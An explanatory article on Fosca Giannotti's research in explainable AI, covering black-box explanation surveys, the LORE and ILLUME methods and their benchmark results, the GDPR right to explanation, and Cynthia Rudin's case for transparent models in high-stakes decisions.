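# Fosca Giannotti on explainable AI and human-centred machine learning

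## Who Giannotti is and how the 2018 survey defines explanation

Fosca Giannotti is a computer scientist in Pisa who works on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people. She studied computer science at the University of Pisa and held posts at Italy's National Research Council (CNR) and abroad, including at UCLA, the Sorbonne and the CWI in Amsterdam. Her background is in data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, which she has applied to human mobility and online social behaviour. Since 1996 she has co-led the KDD (knowledge discovery and data mining) Lab, a joint lab of the University of Pisa, the Scuola Normale Superiore and ISTI-CNR, the CNR's institute for information science. According to her Scuola Normale profile, *Fosca Giannotti*, she was a research director at ISTI-CNR from 2007 and moved to a chair at the Scuola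 Normale in 2021. She remains an associate researcher at ISTI-CNR.

The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists on the EU's behalf, gave Giannotti an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros over five years, as the KDD Lab announced in *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. The project, XAI, ran from 2019 to 2025, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of EU-funded research.

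Her abstract for the grant, on CORDIS's page *Justifying AI decision making*, opens with a story. A wealthy friend asks his bank for a holiday credit card and is offered very little credit. The teller cannot explain why, so he takes the question up to the executives and learns that an algorithm lowered his score. A long investigation then finds the reason, which is that the former owner of his house had bad credit. Nobody at the bank had known this, and without the reason he had nothing to dispute.

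Giannotti objects that the systems in such cases don't give reasons for their decisions and may pick up human prejudices and artifacts of data collection from their training data. She planned to express explanations as logical rules, infer rules for single decisions, and then merge many of them into a simple account of the whole system. She also promised a platform for comparing methods, case studies that prioritised health and fraud detection, and a legal and ethical framework tied to European data protection law.

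### The disputed right to an explanation

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people who face purely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that the regulation creates only a limited "right to be informed". Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that although no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, those three articles do establish one.

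Both sides could cite the text. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to "obtain an explanation of the decision". Article 22's list of safeguards that a company must offer includes human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but not explanation.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has ruled on a case similar to Giannotti's anecdote. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that the GDPR gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the assessment worked and of its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy that right, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The court added that a system's complexity does not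 excuse a company from explaining it.

Seven years earlier, Giannotti and five colleagues at the KDD Lab had warned in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale et al., 2018) that the right would remain a "dead letter" without technology capable of explaining such systems. They quote the law as promising "meaningful explanations", which is stronger than its wording. The judgment supplies the right, but a company whose model nobody can interpret still needs a method for producing the explanation it must give.

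### What counts as an explanation

The survey, by Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Salvatore Ruggieri, Franco Turini, Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi, is the group's best-known work on the subject. The XAI project reports more than 7,000 citations for it in its final CORDIS report, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*. The survey came out in August 2018, before the grant began, and the project used the survey's classification as a starting point.

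Guidotti and colleagues call a predictive model a black box if an observer either does not know its internals or knows them but cannot interpret them. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that an offender will reoffend, is a black box because its maker keeps it secret. A large neural network is also a black box, even when people can inspect every number inside it. Models need to be examined even when they perform well on tests. For example, one image classifier in the literature labelled an animal a wolf rather than a husky solely because there was snow in the background.

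The team defines an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements. A printout of a neural network's weights describes the network exactly, but it is useless to someone who wants a loan. That person would understand "your income was too low", but this may have nothing to do with the refusal. The Court of Justice later made similar demands, requiring a concise and intelligible account of the procedure "actually applied".

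Researchers recognise a small set of models that people can read directly, and the survey names three. These transparent models are:

- **Decision trees.** A tree asks a series of questions (is income below 20,000 euros?) and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Any path from top to bottom can be rewritten as an if-then rule.
- **Rules.** A set of if-then rules is easy to study one rule at a time, but two rules may apply to the same person and give opposite answers. Putting the rules in a fixed order and using the first match cures this, at the price that no rule makes sense without the ones above it.
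- **Linear models.** Each feature of a case pushes the result up or down by a certain amount, and the reader sees the sign and size of each push. When the model fits its data poorly, it may lean on spurious features that are very hard to interpret.

All three become hard to understand as they grow. A tree with thousands of branches may match a black box's predictions perfectly and still be too large for anyone to follow.

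The survey then lists what a good interpretable model should offer. *Interpretability* is how well people can understand the model or its predictions. *Accuracy* is how often the model is right about cases it has not seen. *Fidelity* applies when the interpretable model is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate a black box. It is the share of test cases x for which the surrogate's prediction c(x) equals the black box's prediction b(x).

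A surrogate's accuracy can differ from its fidelity. Suppose a bank tests a black box on 1,000 past loans and it correctly predicts repayment or default in 850 of them, while a surrogate agrees with the black box in 950. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of the 50 disagreements are on loans the black box got right. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat all 150 of the black box's mistakes. This is desirable because the surrogate is meant to show how the black box makes its predictions.

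Guidotti and colleagues also list other desirable properties, including fairness, privacy, robustness to small changes in the data, and monotonicity. For a lender, monotonicity might mean that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The researchers report that people trust a model more when it satisfies such constraints.

### Four problems, one loan system

According to the team, much of the confusion in the field arose because researchers used the same words for different tasks. The survey distinguishes four tasks, and one example can illustrate them all. In this example, a bank uses a neural network, b, that takes a loan application (income, debts, years in the current job, postcode) as input and outputs "grant" or "refuse".

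*Explaining the model* means giving a global explanation, an account of how the network behaves as a whole. The inputs are the network b and a set of applications X. The bank's analyst runs every application through the network and trains a decision tree on the network's answers instead of the real repayment records. The output is the tree, which is called a global surrogate, or something derived from it, such as a ranking of the most important features. The original training data are usually unavailable, so the analyst may have to create more applications by randomly altering the existing ones.

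*Explaining an outcome* means giving a local explanation, one that covers a single applicant. The inputs are the network b and her application x. One way is to collect or generate similar applications, run the network on each, and train a small decision tree on only those results. The explanation is the path her data follow through the tree, such as "debts above 40% of income and less than two years in the job, therefore refuse". The rule may not hold for applicants in other circumstances, and the definition doesn't require it to. LORE, the group's own method, is in this category.

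*Inspecting the model* again takes b and a set of applications, but the output is a picture or text that shows some property of the network. An analyst might vary income across its range, keep everything else in each application fixed, and plot how the average chance of approval changes. The same plot for postcode could show that the network penalises certain districts. This method produces no surrogate, so the analyst couldn't use the plot to work out why the network refused a particular person.

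*Designing a transparent model* means replacing the network with a readable predictor, such as a short list of rules, that makes the decisions itself. The predictor is built from the bank's file of past loans and their known results. The whole list is the global explanation, and the rule that applies to a given applicant is the local one. Fidelity is no longer relevant because the predictor doesn't imitate another model.

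The first three tasks call for post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method reconstructs the logic of an existing black box or displays its behaviour. Researchers have long argued over whether a bank should do this when it could have built a readable model. The survey classifies both approaches without recommending one over the other.

The 2018 survey separates post-hoc methods by whether they depend on the type of model being explained. "Agnostic" methods work on any model because they only give the black box inputs and record its outputs. Other methods use the internals of one type of model and don't work on others. For example, a method that measures distances between the trees in a random forest cannot explain a neural network.

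### What the survey left open

Comprehensibility is half of the definition of explanation, and Guidotti and colleagues found the research weakest there. Most studies that addressed it used size as a proxy, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules, or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The team calls this a rough approximation. In an ordered rule list, for example, counting every condition overstates the burden on a reader whose case matches the first rule. The average number of conditions checked per case is more accurate, but it measures the explanations rather than the model.

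In their February 2018 preprint, Guidotti and colleagues wrote that none of the works they had reviewed ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. In the published version, they corrected this to "only few" and cited two, but they still reported in the conclusion that no work seriously tries to quantify how comprehensible an explanation is to people. Any such measure would have to account for who is reading and how much time they have. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, a loan officer can study a longer one, and a domain expert may prefer a larger model to a smaller one.

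The team also does not demand an explanation for every prediction. If a program reports whether a photograph contains a cat, and the answer has no important consequences, "we can accept any black box". The need for an explanation therefore depends on how people use a prediction, and the same image classifier could need one in some uses but not in others.

The survey's concluding section names several open questions. The most basic is what counts as an explanation. Some researchers returned rules, others a tree or a typical example, and the field had no common formal definition or list of properties, such as soundness and completeness, that every explanation should guarantee. Another question concerns hidden inputs. Nearly all the methods assume that the analyst knows every feature the black box uses, but a lender may link an application to outside data that the applicant never supplied. This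 happened to Giannotti's friend, and a surrogate built only from his application form would have missed the previous owner of his house. The last question is whether a system could learn directly from explanations, as one software agent had done with the video game Mario Bros.

Three years later, part of the same group reorganised the scheme in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), which sorts methods by the kind of data and the kind of explanation the user gets. Someone with a table of loan records can choose among feature rankings, rules, typical examples and counterfactuals, while someone with images can get a map of the pixels that mattered. The survey still labels each method as local or global, and as post-hoc or transparent.

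The 2021 survey also puts methods through numerical tests. One is stability, which Bodria and colleagues measure by comparing a case x with similar cases x′:

L = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the explanation for x, and a large L means that two nearly identical applicants can receive very different explanations. Another test, faithfulness, removes the features that an explanation ranks as important and checks whether the black box's performance drops accordingly. A computer can run both tests without a human reader, so they help assess whether an explanation is an accurate proxy but do not resolve the complaint about comprehensibility in the 2018 survey.

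The 2018 survey's list of explanation types had no separate entry for counterfactuals, which state what would have to differ in a case for the decision to change. Counterfactuals have since gained legal weight. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice of the EU suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

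## How LORE and ILLUME explain a decision

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) is the central method of Giannotti's ERC project and produces both rules and counterfactuals. The six researchers who wrote the 2018 survey released it a few months after the survey's preprint. A model's decision boundary is the line between the cases it accepts and the cases it refuses. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) start from the premise that this line is probably simple close to any one loan applicant, though it may be too complex for a short rule to describe across all possible applicants. A small surrogate model can therefore copy the line near that applicant.

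LORE is agnostic and does not need the black box's training data. It works on tables of data and yes-or-no decisions. The analyst must be able to query the black box as often as necessary, which the team considers realistic in a court case or when a company stress-tests its own product. A refused applicant has no such access, so a lender, regulator or court would normally have to run the method for her.

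### Generating similar cases

Few real applicants may closely resemble the person who wants an explanation, so LORE generates about 1,000 artificial ones. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with copies of her application, x, and runs for ten rounds. In each round it keeps the highest-scoring applications, swaps values between some pairs, and randomly changes values in others. A random change might turn a 25-year-old clerk who wants 10,000 into a 27-year-old clerk who wants 7,000.

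LORE runs this algorithm twice, and each run supplies half of the neighbourhood. One run looks for applicants who get the same decision as x, and the other looks for applicants who get the opposite decision. The scores for a candidate z are:

fitness₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

fitness≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here b is the black box, and I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The distance d runs from 0 for identical applications to 1 for very different ones. The first term raises the score of candidates that get the decision sought in that run, and the second raises the score of candidates that resemble x. The third subtracts 1 from the score of exact copies of x, which would otherwise score highest in the first run and add no information.

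Suppose a candidate lies at distance 0.1 from x and gets the same decision as x. It scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the first run, while a copy of x scores 1. A candidate at the same distance with the opposite decision scores 0.9. In the second run, the candidate with the opposite decision scores 1.9, the one with the same decision scores 0.9, and a copy of x scores 0.

The neighbourhood therefore contains both approvals and refusals, all as close to x as the algorithm can find. If it contained only refusals, a surrogate couldn't learn what separates them from approvals. In a two-feature example, Guidotti and colleagues show that their algorithm's synthetic cases cluster around the decision boundary, while randomly sampled cases are more spread out.

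### From a tree to two kinds of rule

LORE then trains a decision tree on the black box's predictions for the synthetic cases, and the path that x follows becomes the rule for the decision. Paths that end in the opposite decision supply the counterfactual rules.

The team's example is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whom the bank has refused a loan. Her path gives the rule "age 25 or under, clerk, income 900 or less, therefore deny". Four other paths in the tree end in "grant". LORE counts how many conditions on each path she fails to meet:

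| Path to "grant" | Conditions she fails | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | Income | 1 |
| Age above 17 and up to 25, other job | Job | 1 |
| Age above 25, income 1,500 or less, other job | Age, job | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | Age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps only the paths with the lowest count, which are the first two. According to the tree, the bank would have approved her if she had earned slightly more than 900 or had a different job. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both counterfactual rules, but this is an error for "grant".)

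The count treats all conditions as equally hard to meet, so earning 101 more and changing occupation each count as one. The advice can also stop being valid as the applicant gets older. The same tree refuses clerks over 25 who earn 1,500 or less, so if she took four years to raise her income to 1,000, she would still be refused.

### What the 2018 tests found

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about people. *Adult* has 48,842 records and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *Compas* has more than 10,000 defendants with COMPAS risk scores, and *german* has 1,000 people labelled as good or bad borrowers. The team trained three kinds of black box on each dataset: a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight or curved boundary.

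One test supports the premise that boundaries are simpler locally. The team compared LORE's local trees with a single tree trained on all the test cases. On *compas*, the single tree was 12 levels deep, while LORE's trees averaged fewer than five. On *german*, LORE's trees matched the black box's answer for the explained person 92.5% of the time, against 88% for the single tree. LORE's lead in fidelity was much larger, at 0.988 to 0.571, but the team measured each tree's fidelity on its own training cases, so the two scores come from different sets of cases.

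In another test, LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the explained case 96.2% of the time, averaged over datasets and black boxes. In the other 3.8%, the rule explained a decision that the black box had not made.

The counterfactuals did much worse. For each one, the team made the smallest change that the rule allowed, such as raising the clerk's income to just over 900, and gave the new case to the black box. The tree and the black box agreed on only 58.8% of these cases, so a person who followed the explanation exactly would fail to get the predicted result about two times in five. One likely reason is that the smallest change puts the case right at the tree's boundary, where a slight error in the tree matters most. Four simpler ways of choosing the neighbourhood did even worse, with agreement between 34.9% and 50.1%.

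The team also compared LORE with LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME generates random cases around x, fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for them, and reports the weight of each feature. LORE matched the black box's prediction for the explained case more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model. Its largest lead was with the random forest on *compas* (94.1% to 82.6%). LIME scored higher with the neural network on *german* (100% to 98%) and *adult* (99.8% to 91.8%), and marginally higher with the SVM on *adult* (98.7% to 98.5%).

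Guidotti and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to follow than LIME's weights. In their example, LIME gives the length of a loan a weight of 0.11, meaning a longer loan would have shifted the prediction by 0.11 on average. Their claim that rules are easier to follow is plausible, but they left testing it on readers to future work.

Anchor, a later method by LIME's creators, also returns a rule. It adds conditions until it estimates that the rule is right at least 95% of the time, and it offers no counterfactuals. To measure stability, Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times on each case and compared the features in the resulting rules. A score of 1 means that every run used the same features. LORE was more stable for every dataset and black box. With the SVM, it scored 0.82 to Anchor's 0.32 on *german*, but only 0.71 to 0.70 on *compas*. Scores below 1 mean that even LORE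 could give the same person different reasons on different runs. The score compares only features, not thresholds, so "income above 900" and "income above 1,400" count as the same.

### Advice that nobody can follow

For one *compas* defendant whom the black box rated high-risk, LORE's counterfactuals said the rating would have been different if he were over 40 or Native American. He cannot make either change, and Guidotti and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a footnote saying that people cannot lower their age or change their race.

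The group responded with a stable and actionable version of LORE, published in 2024. The user lists the features that cannot change, or can change in only one direction, and the method discards any counterfactual rule that breaks these constraints. If the clerk in the loan example could not change jobs, only the advice to earn more would remain. A judge might leave race unconstrained, because a counterfactual that depends on it could expose discrimination in the risk score.

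To improve stability, the new version generates several neighbourhoods, trains a tree on each, and merges the trees into one before extracting rules. Random differences between the neighbourhoods then partly cancel out. The new version also handles decisions with more than two outcomes, as well as images and text.

### Extensions to other kinds of data

Researchers in the ERC project adapted LORE in several ways. CORDIS lists Giannotti as a co-author of the GLocalX and LASTS papers, but not of the ABELE or Doctor XAI papers.

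- **GLocalX** merges many local rules into a global explanation, as Giannotti had proposed in her grant application.
- **ABELE** explains image classifiers. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild it, to generate similar images that get the same label or a different one.
- **LASTS** applies the same idea to time series, which are measurements taken in sequence.
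- **Doctor XAI** explains predictions from a patient's medical history. It uses a medical ontology, a structured map of how medical concepts relate, to create realistic synthetic patients.

The project's final report, published on CORDIS, also lists a public software library, which runs the platform Giannotti had promised for comparing methods. The project produced about 150 publications, and 14 doctoral students wrote theses on explainable AI.

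### ILLUME: one explainer for every case

LORE and LIME must build a new surrogate for every person, which takes time, and their random neighbourhoods make the explanations unstable. A global surrogate avoids both problems but may miss how the black box treats particular people. In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), Piaggesi, Guidotti, Giannotti and Pedreschi tried to combine the advantages of both approaches in a method called ILLUME.

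ILLUME first trains a neural network called a meta-encoder. For each application x, the meta-encoder outputs a table of weights, W(x), which converts the original features into a smaller or larger set of new ones:

z_r = Σ_j W_j,r(x) · x_j

Each new feature z_r is a weighted sum of the person's original features x_j, so the map is linear for any one person. But the weights differ between people, so the map as a whole can follow a complicated boundary.

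The next step is to train one simple surrogate on everyone's new features to predict the black box's decisions. If the surrogate is a logistic regression, a linear model for predicting probabilities, it gives each new feature a coefficient β_r that is the same for everyone. ILLUME then calculates how much original feature j matters for a particular person:

ψ_j = Σ_r β_r · W_j,r(x)

In the paper's example, a lender has rejected Alice, who is 25, earns 15,000 and is highly educated. ILLUME's explanation gives income an importance of 0.8, education 0.5 and age −0.2. The paper does not give the weights behind these values, but they would result if Alice's new features were z₁ = −0.2 × age + 0.4 × income and z₂ = 0.2 × age + 0.5 × education, with coefficients of 2 and 1. The importance of income would then be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, that of education 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and that of age 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.2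 = −0.2.

If the surrogate is a decision tree, ILLUME translates its conditions on the new features into limits on the original ones. For example, Bob is 18, earns 25,000 and has little education. The rule ILLUME gives for him is that applicants are rejected if they are 20 or under, earn 30,000 or less and have no education beyond a bachelor's degree. ILLUME calculates each limit by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed, so the limits may be inaccurate if several features change together.

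The meta-encoder's training objective has five parts:

L = L_x + λ_y·L_y + λ_st·L_st + λ_so·L_so + λ_co·L_co

L_x keeps people with similar data close together in the new space, and L_y does the same for people who get similar predictions from the black box. L_st penalises large differences between the weights of nearly identical people, which should make explanations more stable. L_so encourages the new features to draw on different original features, and L_co discourages correlations between them. Each λ sets how much its term counts. Users can also limit how many original features go into each new one.

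The black box's predictions are used in training but are not an input to the meta-encoder. If they were, the new features could contain the answer the surrogate has to predict.

ILLUME's explanations have two weaknesses. The meta-encoder is a neural network, so Alice can check the sum but cannot see why she received those weights. The surrogate also sometimes disagrees with the black box. If this happens in Alice's case, ILLUME gives her the explanation for the nearest person who got the same decision and for whom the surrogate agreed with the black box.

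### How ILLUME compares

Piaggesi and colleagues first tested ILLUME on synthetic classifiers, for which they knew how much each feature contributed to a decision. They scored how closely each explanation's feature weights matched these true contributions, with 1 as a perfect match. They compared ILLUME with LIME and with SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.588, LIME 0.420 and SHAP 0.303. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, ILLUME's score fell to 0.077. This was still higher than LIME's 0.054 and SHAP's 0.030, but all three methods' explanations bore little relation to the true contributions. A plain logistic regression on the original features scored slightly higher than ILLUME, at 0.080.

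ILLUME did less well on rules. LORE scored higher with four features (0.557 to 0.531) and eight (0.346 to 0.339), while ILLUME scored higher with 16 or more. An ordinary decision tree beat ILLUME at every feature count. The team had expected this, because the true rules in this test came from decision trees.

The team then used 18 real datasets, where the true reasons are unknown. They measured stability by comparing explanations for similar people who got the same decision. Their measure of faithfulness, unlike the one in the 2021 survey, checks whether people with similar predictions also get similar explanations. Higher is better in both columns:

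| Method | Type of explanation | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | Feature weights | 0.959 | 0.656 |
| LIME | Feature weights | 0.978 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | Feature weights | 0.373 | 0.663 |
| ILLUME | Rules | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| Same linear map for everyone | Rules | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| LORE | Rules | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| Anchor | Rules | 0.221 | 0.600 |

For feature weights, ILLUME came a close second on both measures, while LIME and SHAP each did well on only one. The comparison slightly favours ILLUME because its two scores come from versions with different training settings. For rules, ILLUME was the most faithful, but using the same linear map for every case gave more stable explanations. LORE did poorly on both measures, even though the paper cites the 2024 version, which the group designed for stability.

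ILLUME's clearest advantage is speed. Piaggesi and colleagues report that, with 64 features, LIME took about 28 seconds to explain one case and SHAP about 26. ILLUME took about 5 milliseconds, after a single training run of 8 seconds. With four features, SHAP took a tenth of a second per case, so ILLUME, which took 13 seconds to train, would save time only for someone who wanted more than about a hundred explanations.

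### A grant for medical research

In January 2026 the European Research Council (2026) named Giannotti leader of a new project, ILLUME-4-Science, which it is funding through a proof-of-concept grant. These grants help researchers who already hold grants from the council turn their results into applications. Each is worth about 150,000 euros, according to the Italian Institute of Technology.

The project's summary on CORDIS describes plans to apply ILLUME to pharmacology and cancer research with biomedical scientists. According to the summary, an explanation is often more important than a prediction in these fields because it can suggest new hypotheses. The plans also include adding a user interface and extending ILLUME to images, time series, and genetic and protein data. Genetic datasets often have thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to a given disease, and ILLUME's explanations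 were already far from the truth with 64 features. CORDIS gave no start date as of May 2026, so it is unclear whether work has begun.

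## Whether explanations after the fact deserve trust

LORE and ILLUME both start from a black box that someone has already chosen to use. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds transparent models, challenges this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people should choose a transparent model instead of explaining a black box after the fact.

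### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's main argument concerns fidelity. An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would be a readable version of the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and she thinks this is enough to make people distrust both models.

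Even if a bank checks that the surrogate and the black box agree about a particular applicant, they may agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear surrogate for COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that has no access to it. The surrogate's explanation would then be that a defendant was rated high-risk because he is black, which could predict the score well but misdescribe how COMPAS produced it.

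Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. Defendants could check these rules themselves. According to Rudin, the error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She points out that if clerks mistype 1% of these entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file.

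She also calls it a "myth" that accuracy requires a black box. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data come as a table of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions considerably.

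Rudin accepts that transparent models can take more expertise and computing time to build, but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile to avoid flawed decisions about someone's liberty or health. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

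### Giannotti's answer

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Trustworthy AI*, an audience member asked Giannotti (2021) whether it would be better to use a linear model in the first place if it can explain a deep neural network. The question resembled Rudin's objection. Giannotti agreed that anyone who can learn a transparent model from scratch should keep it. She recommended local explainers when nobody can build a good global surrogate. She said it is still very difficult to build a transparent equivalent of a black box that performs well because it draws on many features. Researchers hope to build such equivalents by combining logical rules with neural networks, but she thought this was "still very far away".

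The two therefore agree on what to do when a transparent model performs as well as the black box. Giannotti's answer also limits Rudin's argument about fidelity. A local rule could match a bank's neural network for every applicant who resembles the clerk in LORE's example, but the bank couldn't replace the network with it because the rule doesn't cover anyone else. Rudin's partial response is that some transparent models are large as a whole but give each person a short explanation.

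Their remaining disagreement is mostly factual, about how often someone can build a transparent model that is as accurate as the black box. The approaches also differ in practice, because a court that wants to examine COMPAS today cannot make its owner replace it with three rules, but it may be able to order access and run an explainer.

### How often transparent models are as accurate

For tables of data, recent tests mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven generalised additive models with seven standard machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Generalised additive models fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, so a reader can see how the score changes with income or age.

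Additive models are poorly suited to features that matter in combination. For example, high debts might be a bad sign only for people who have just started a job, and separate curves for debts and years in the job cannot represent this. Modellers can add a term for the combination, but each added term makes the model harder to read. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when complex combinations dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents an additive model made of simple rules that did well on classification but was less accurate than tree ensembles at predicting Californian house prices and wine quality.

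Black boxes are also improving. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, recent neural networks matched or beat boosted decision trees, a strong and widely used type of black box for tables. Some of the networks were foundation models, which developers train in advance for use on new tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a way to make such a model partly readable. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of the known outcomes of past cases, so a loan officer could see which earlier borrowers counted and by how much. The modified model's accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original's. However, a neural network still computes which borrowers resemble each other, and the officer cannot read that part.

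Finding the right transparent model can be hard. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with black boxes. In classification tasks, such as deciding whether to grant a loan, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which one would be. A bank that gets poor results from one decision tree therefore hasn't shown that it needs a black box. It would have to try several transparent models before it could say that Giannotti's exception applied, which is a good argument for Rudin's weaker proposal.

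The exception is hard to justify for the data on which Giannotti's group first tested LORE, because all three datasets were tables and one was small. It is more plausible for images and long medical histories, which these comparisons did not cover. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but she thinks researchers can make those models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

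### Unstable explanations and private data

Another questioner in 2021 asked Giannotti about decision trees as surrogates. Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, and a tree may use one of two correlated features and ignore the other. Many sets of rules might therefore explain the same black box about equally well. Giannotti replied that explainers often include a random step that can produce very different explanations for the same case, and that their designers must make them robust. The group attempted this in its 2024 version of LORE.

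Making an explainer more robust reduces the randomness but does not answer the other part of the objection. Suppose applicants with higher incomes tend to have more education. One surrogate might attribute a refusal to low income and another to lack of education, with equal fidelity. A method that gives the income rule every time is perfectly stable but may still be wrong about the network. In the ILLUME tests, LIME's explanations were the most stable and the least faithful. Retraining a transparent model can also change its rules, but the model still makes its decisions by whatever rules it has. When several explanations fit equally well, a model's owner may benefit from showing people one rather than another.

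Explanations can also expose private data. Suppose a bank publishes a surrogate tree with a branch that describes a single customer in the training records. Someone who knows her age, job and postcode could find the branch and learn that she was in the bank's files, and perhaps that she had defaulted. CORDIS lists two papers from 2022 in which Francesca Naretto, Anna Monreale and Giannotti examined the privacy risks of global explainers. According to CORDIS, Giannotti's project also developed algorithms for weighing the benefits of explanations against such risks. Rudin suggests that privacy problems could be easier to detect and avoid in a transparent model, but publishing one trained on real customers' records could expose them in the same way.

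### Testing explanations on health professionals

Even an accurate explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people decide. Some users discount advice because it comes from an algorithm (*algorithm aversion*), while others rely on the system too much and accept its mistakes (*automation bias*). Giannotti's project aims for calibrated trust, where people rely on a system only when it is right.

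In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta, Giannotti and Pedreschi tested how explanations affect reliance on AI advice. They recruited 31 healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read a patient's medical history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. Participants then saw the prediction of Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts diagnoses from past ones, and gave a second estimate.

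Every participant did this for two similar patients in random order, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation from Doctor XAI. The screen showed each past diagnosis as a dot. Blue dots marked the diagnoses that mattered most for the prediction, and yellow dots marked missing ones that would have changed it. A short text summarised the explanation.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

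weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a nurse first estimates a risk of 30%, the advice is 70%, and she then says 50%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The same weight can accompany a better or worse estimate, depending on the patient's true risk. If that risk is 70%, her error has fallen from 40 points to 20, but if it is 10%, her error has risen from 20 points to 40. The formula also ignores direction, so a nurse who reacted to the advice by dropping from 30% to 10% would score 0.5 as well.

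In the experiment, the advice was always that the patient would have a heart attack, which the team coded as 100%. The median weight participants gave this advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = 0.002), so at least half of them did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. A weight of 0.31 would move someone who started at 40% to about 59%.

Explanations made no significant difference to the other measures, which were how much people's confidence changed after the advice (p = 0.869), how much they said they trusted the system (p = 0.881), and whether they intended to use it (p = 0.076). People who rated the explanation more highly did report more trust.

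The comments help explain these results. About half of the participants asked for an explanation when they had only the prediction, and one nurse called that version "too simple". Yet most were dissatisfied with the explanation they got. A 24-year-old doctor had expected it to make the decision easier, but said the screen showed too much and deciding became "a lengthy and arduous process". Others worried that the system would replace human judgement, and one said it "takes away the thinking". A nurse, however, thought the tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to discharge them.

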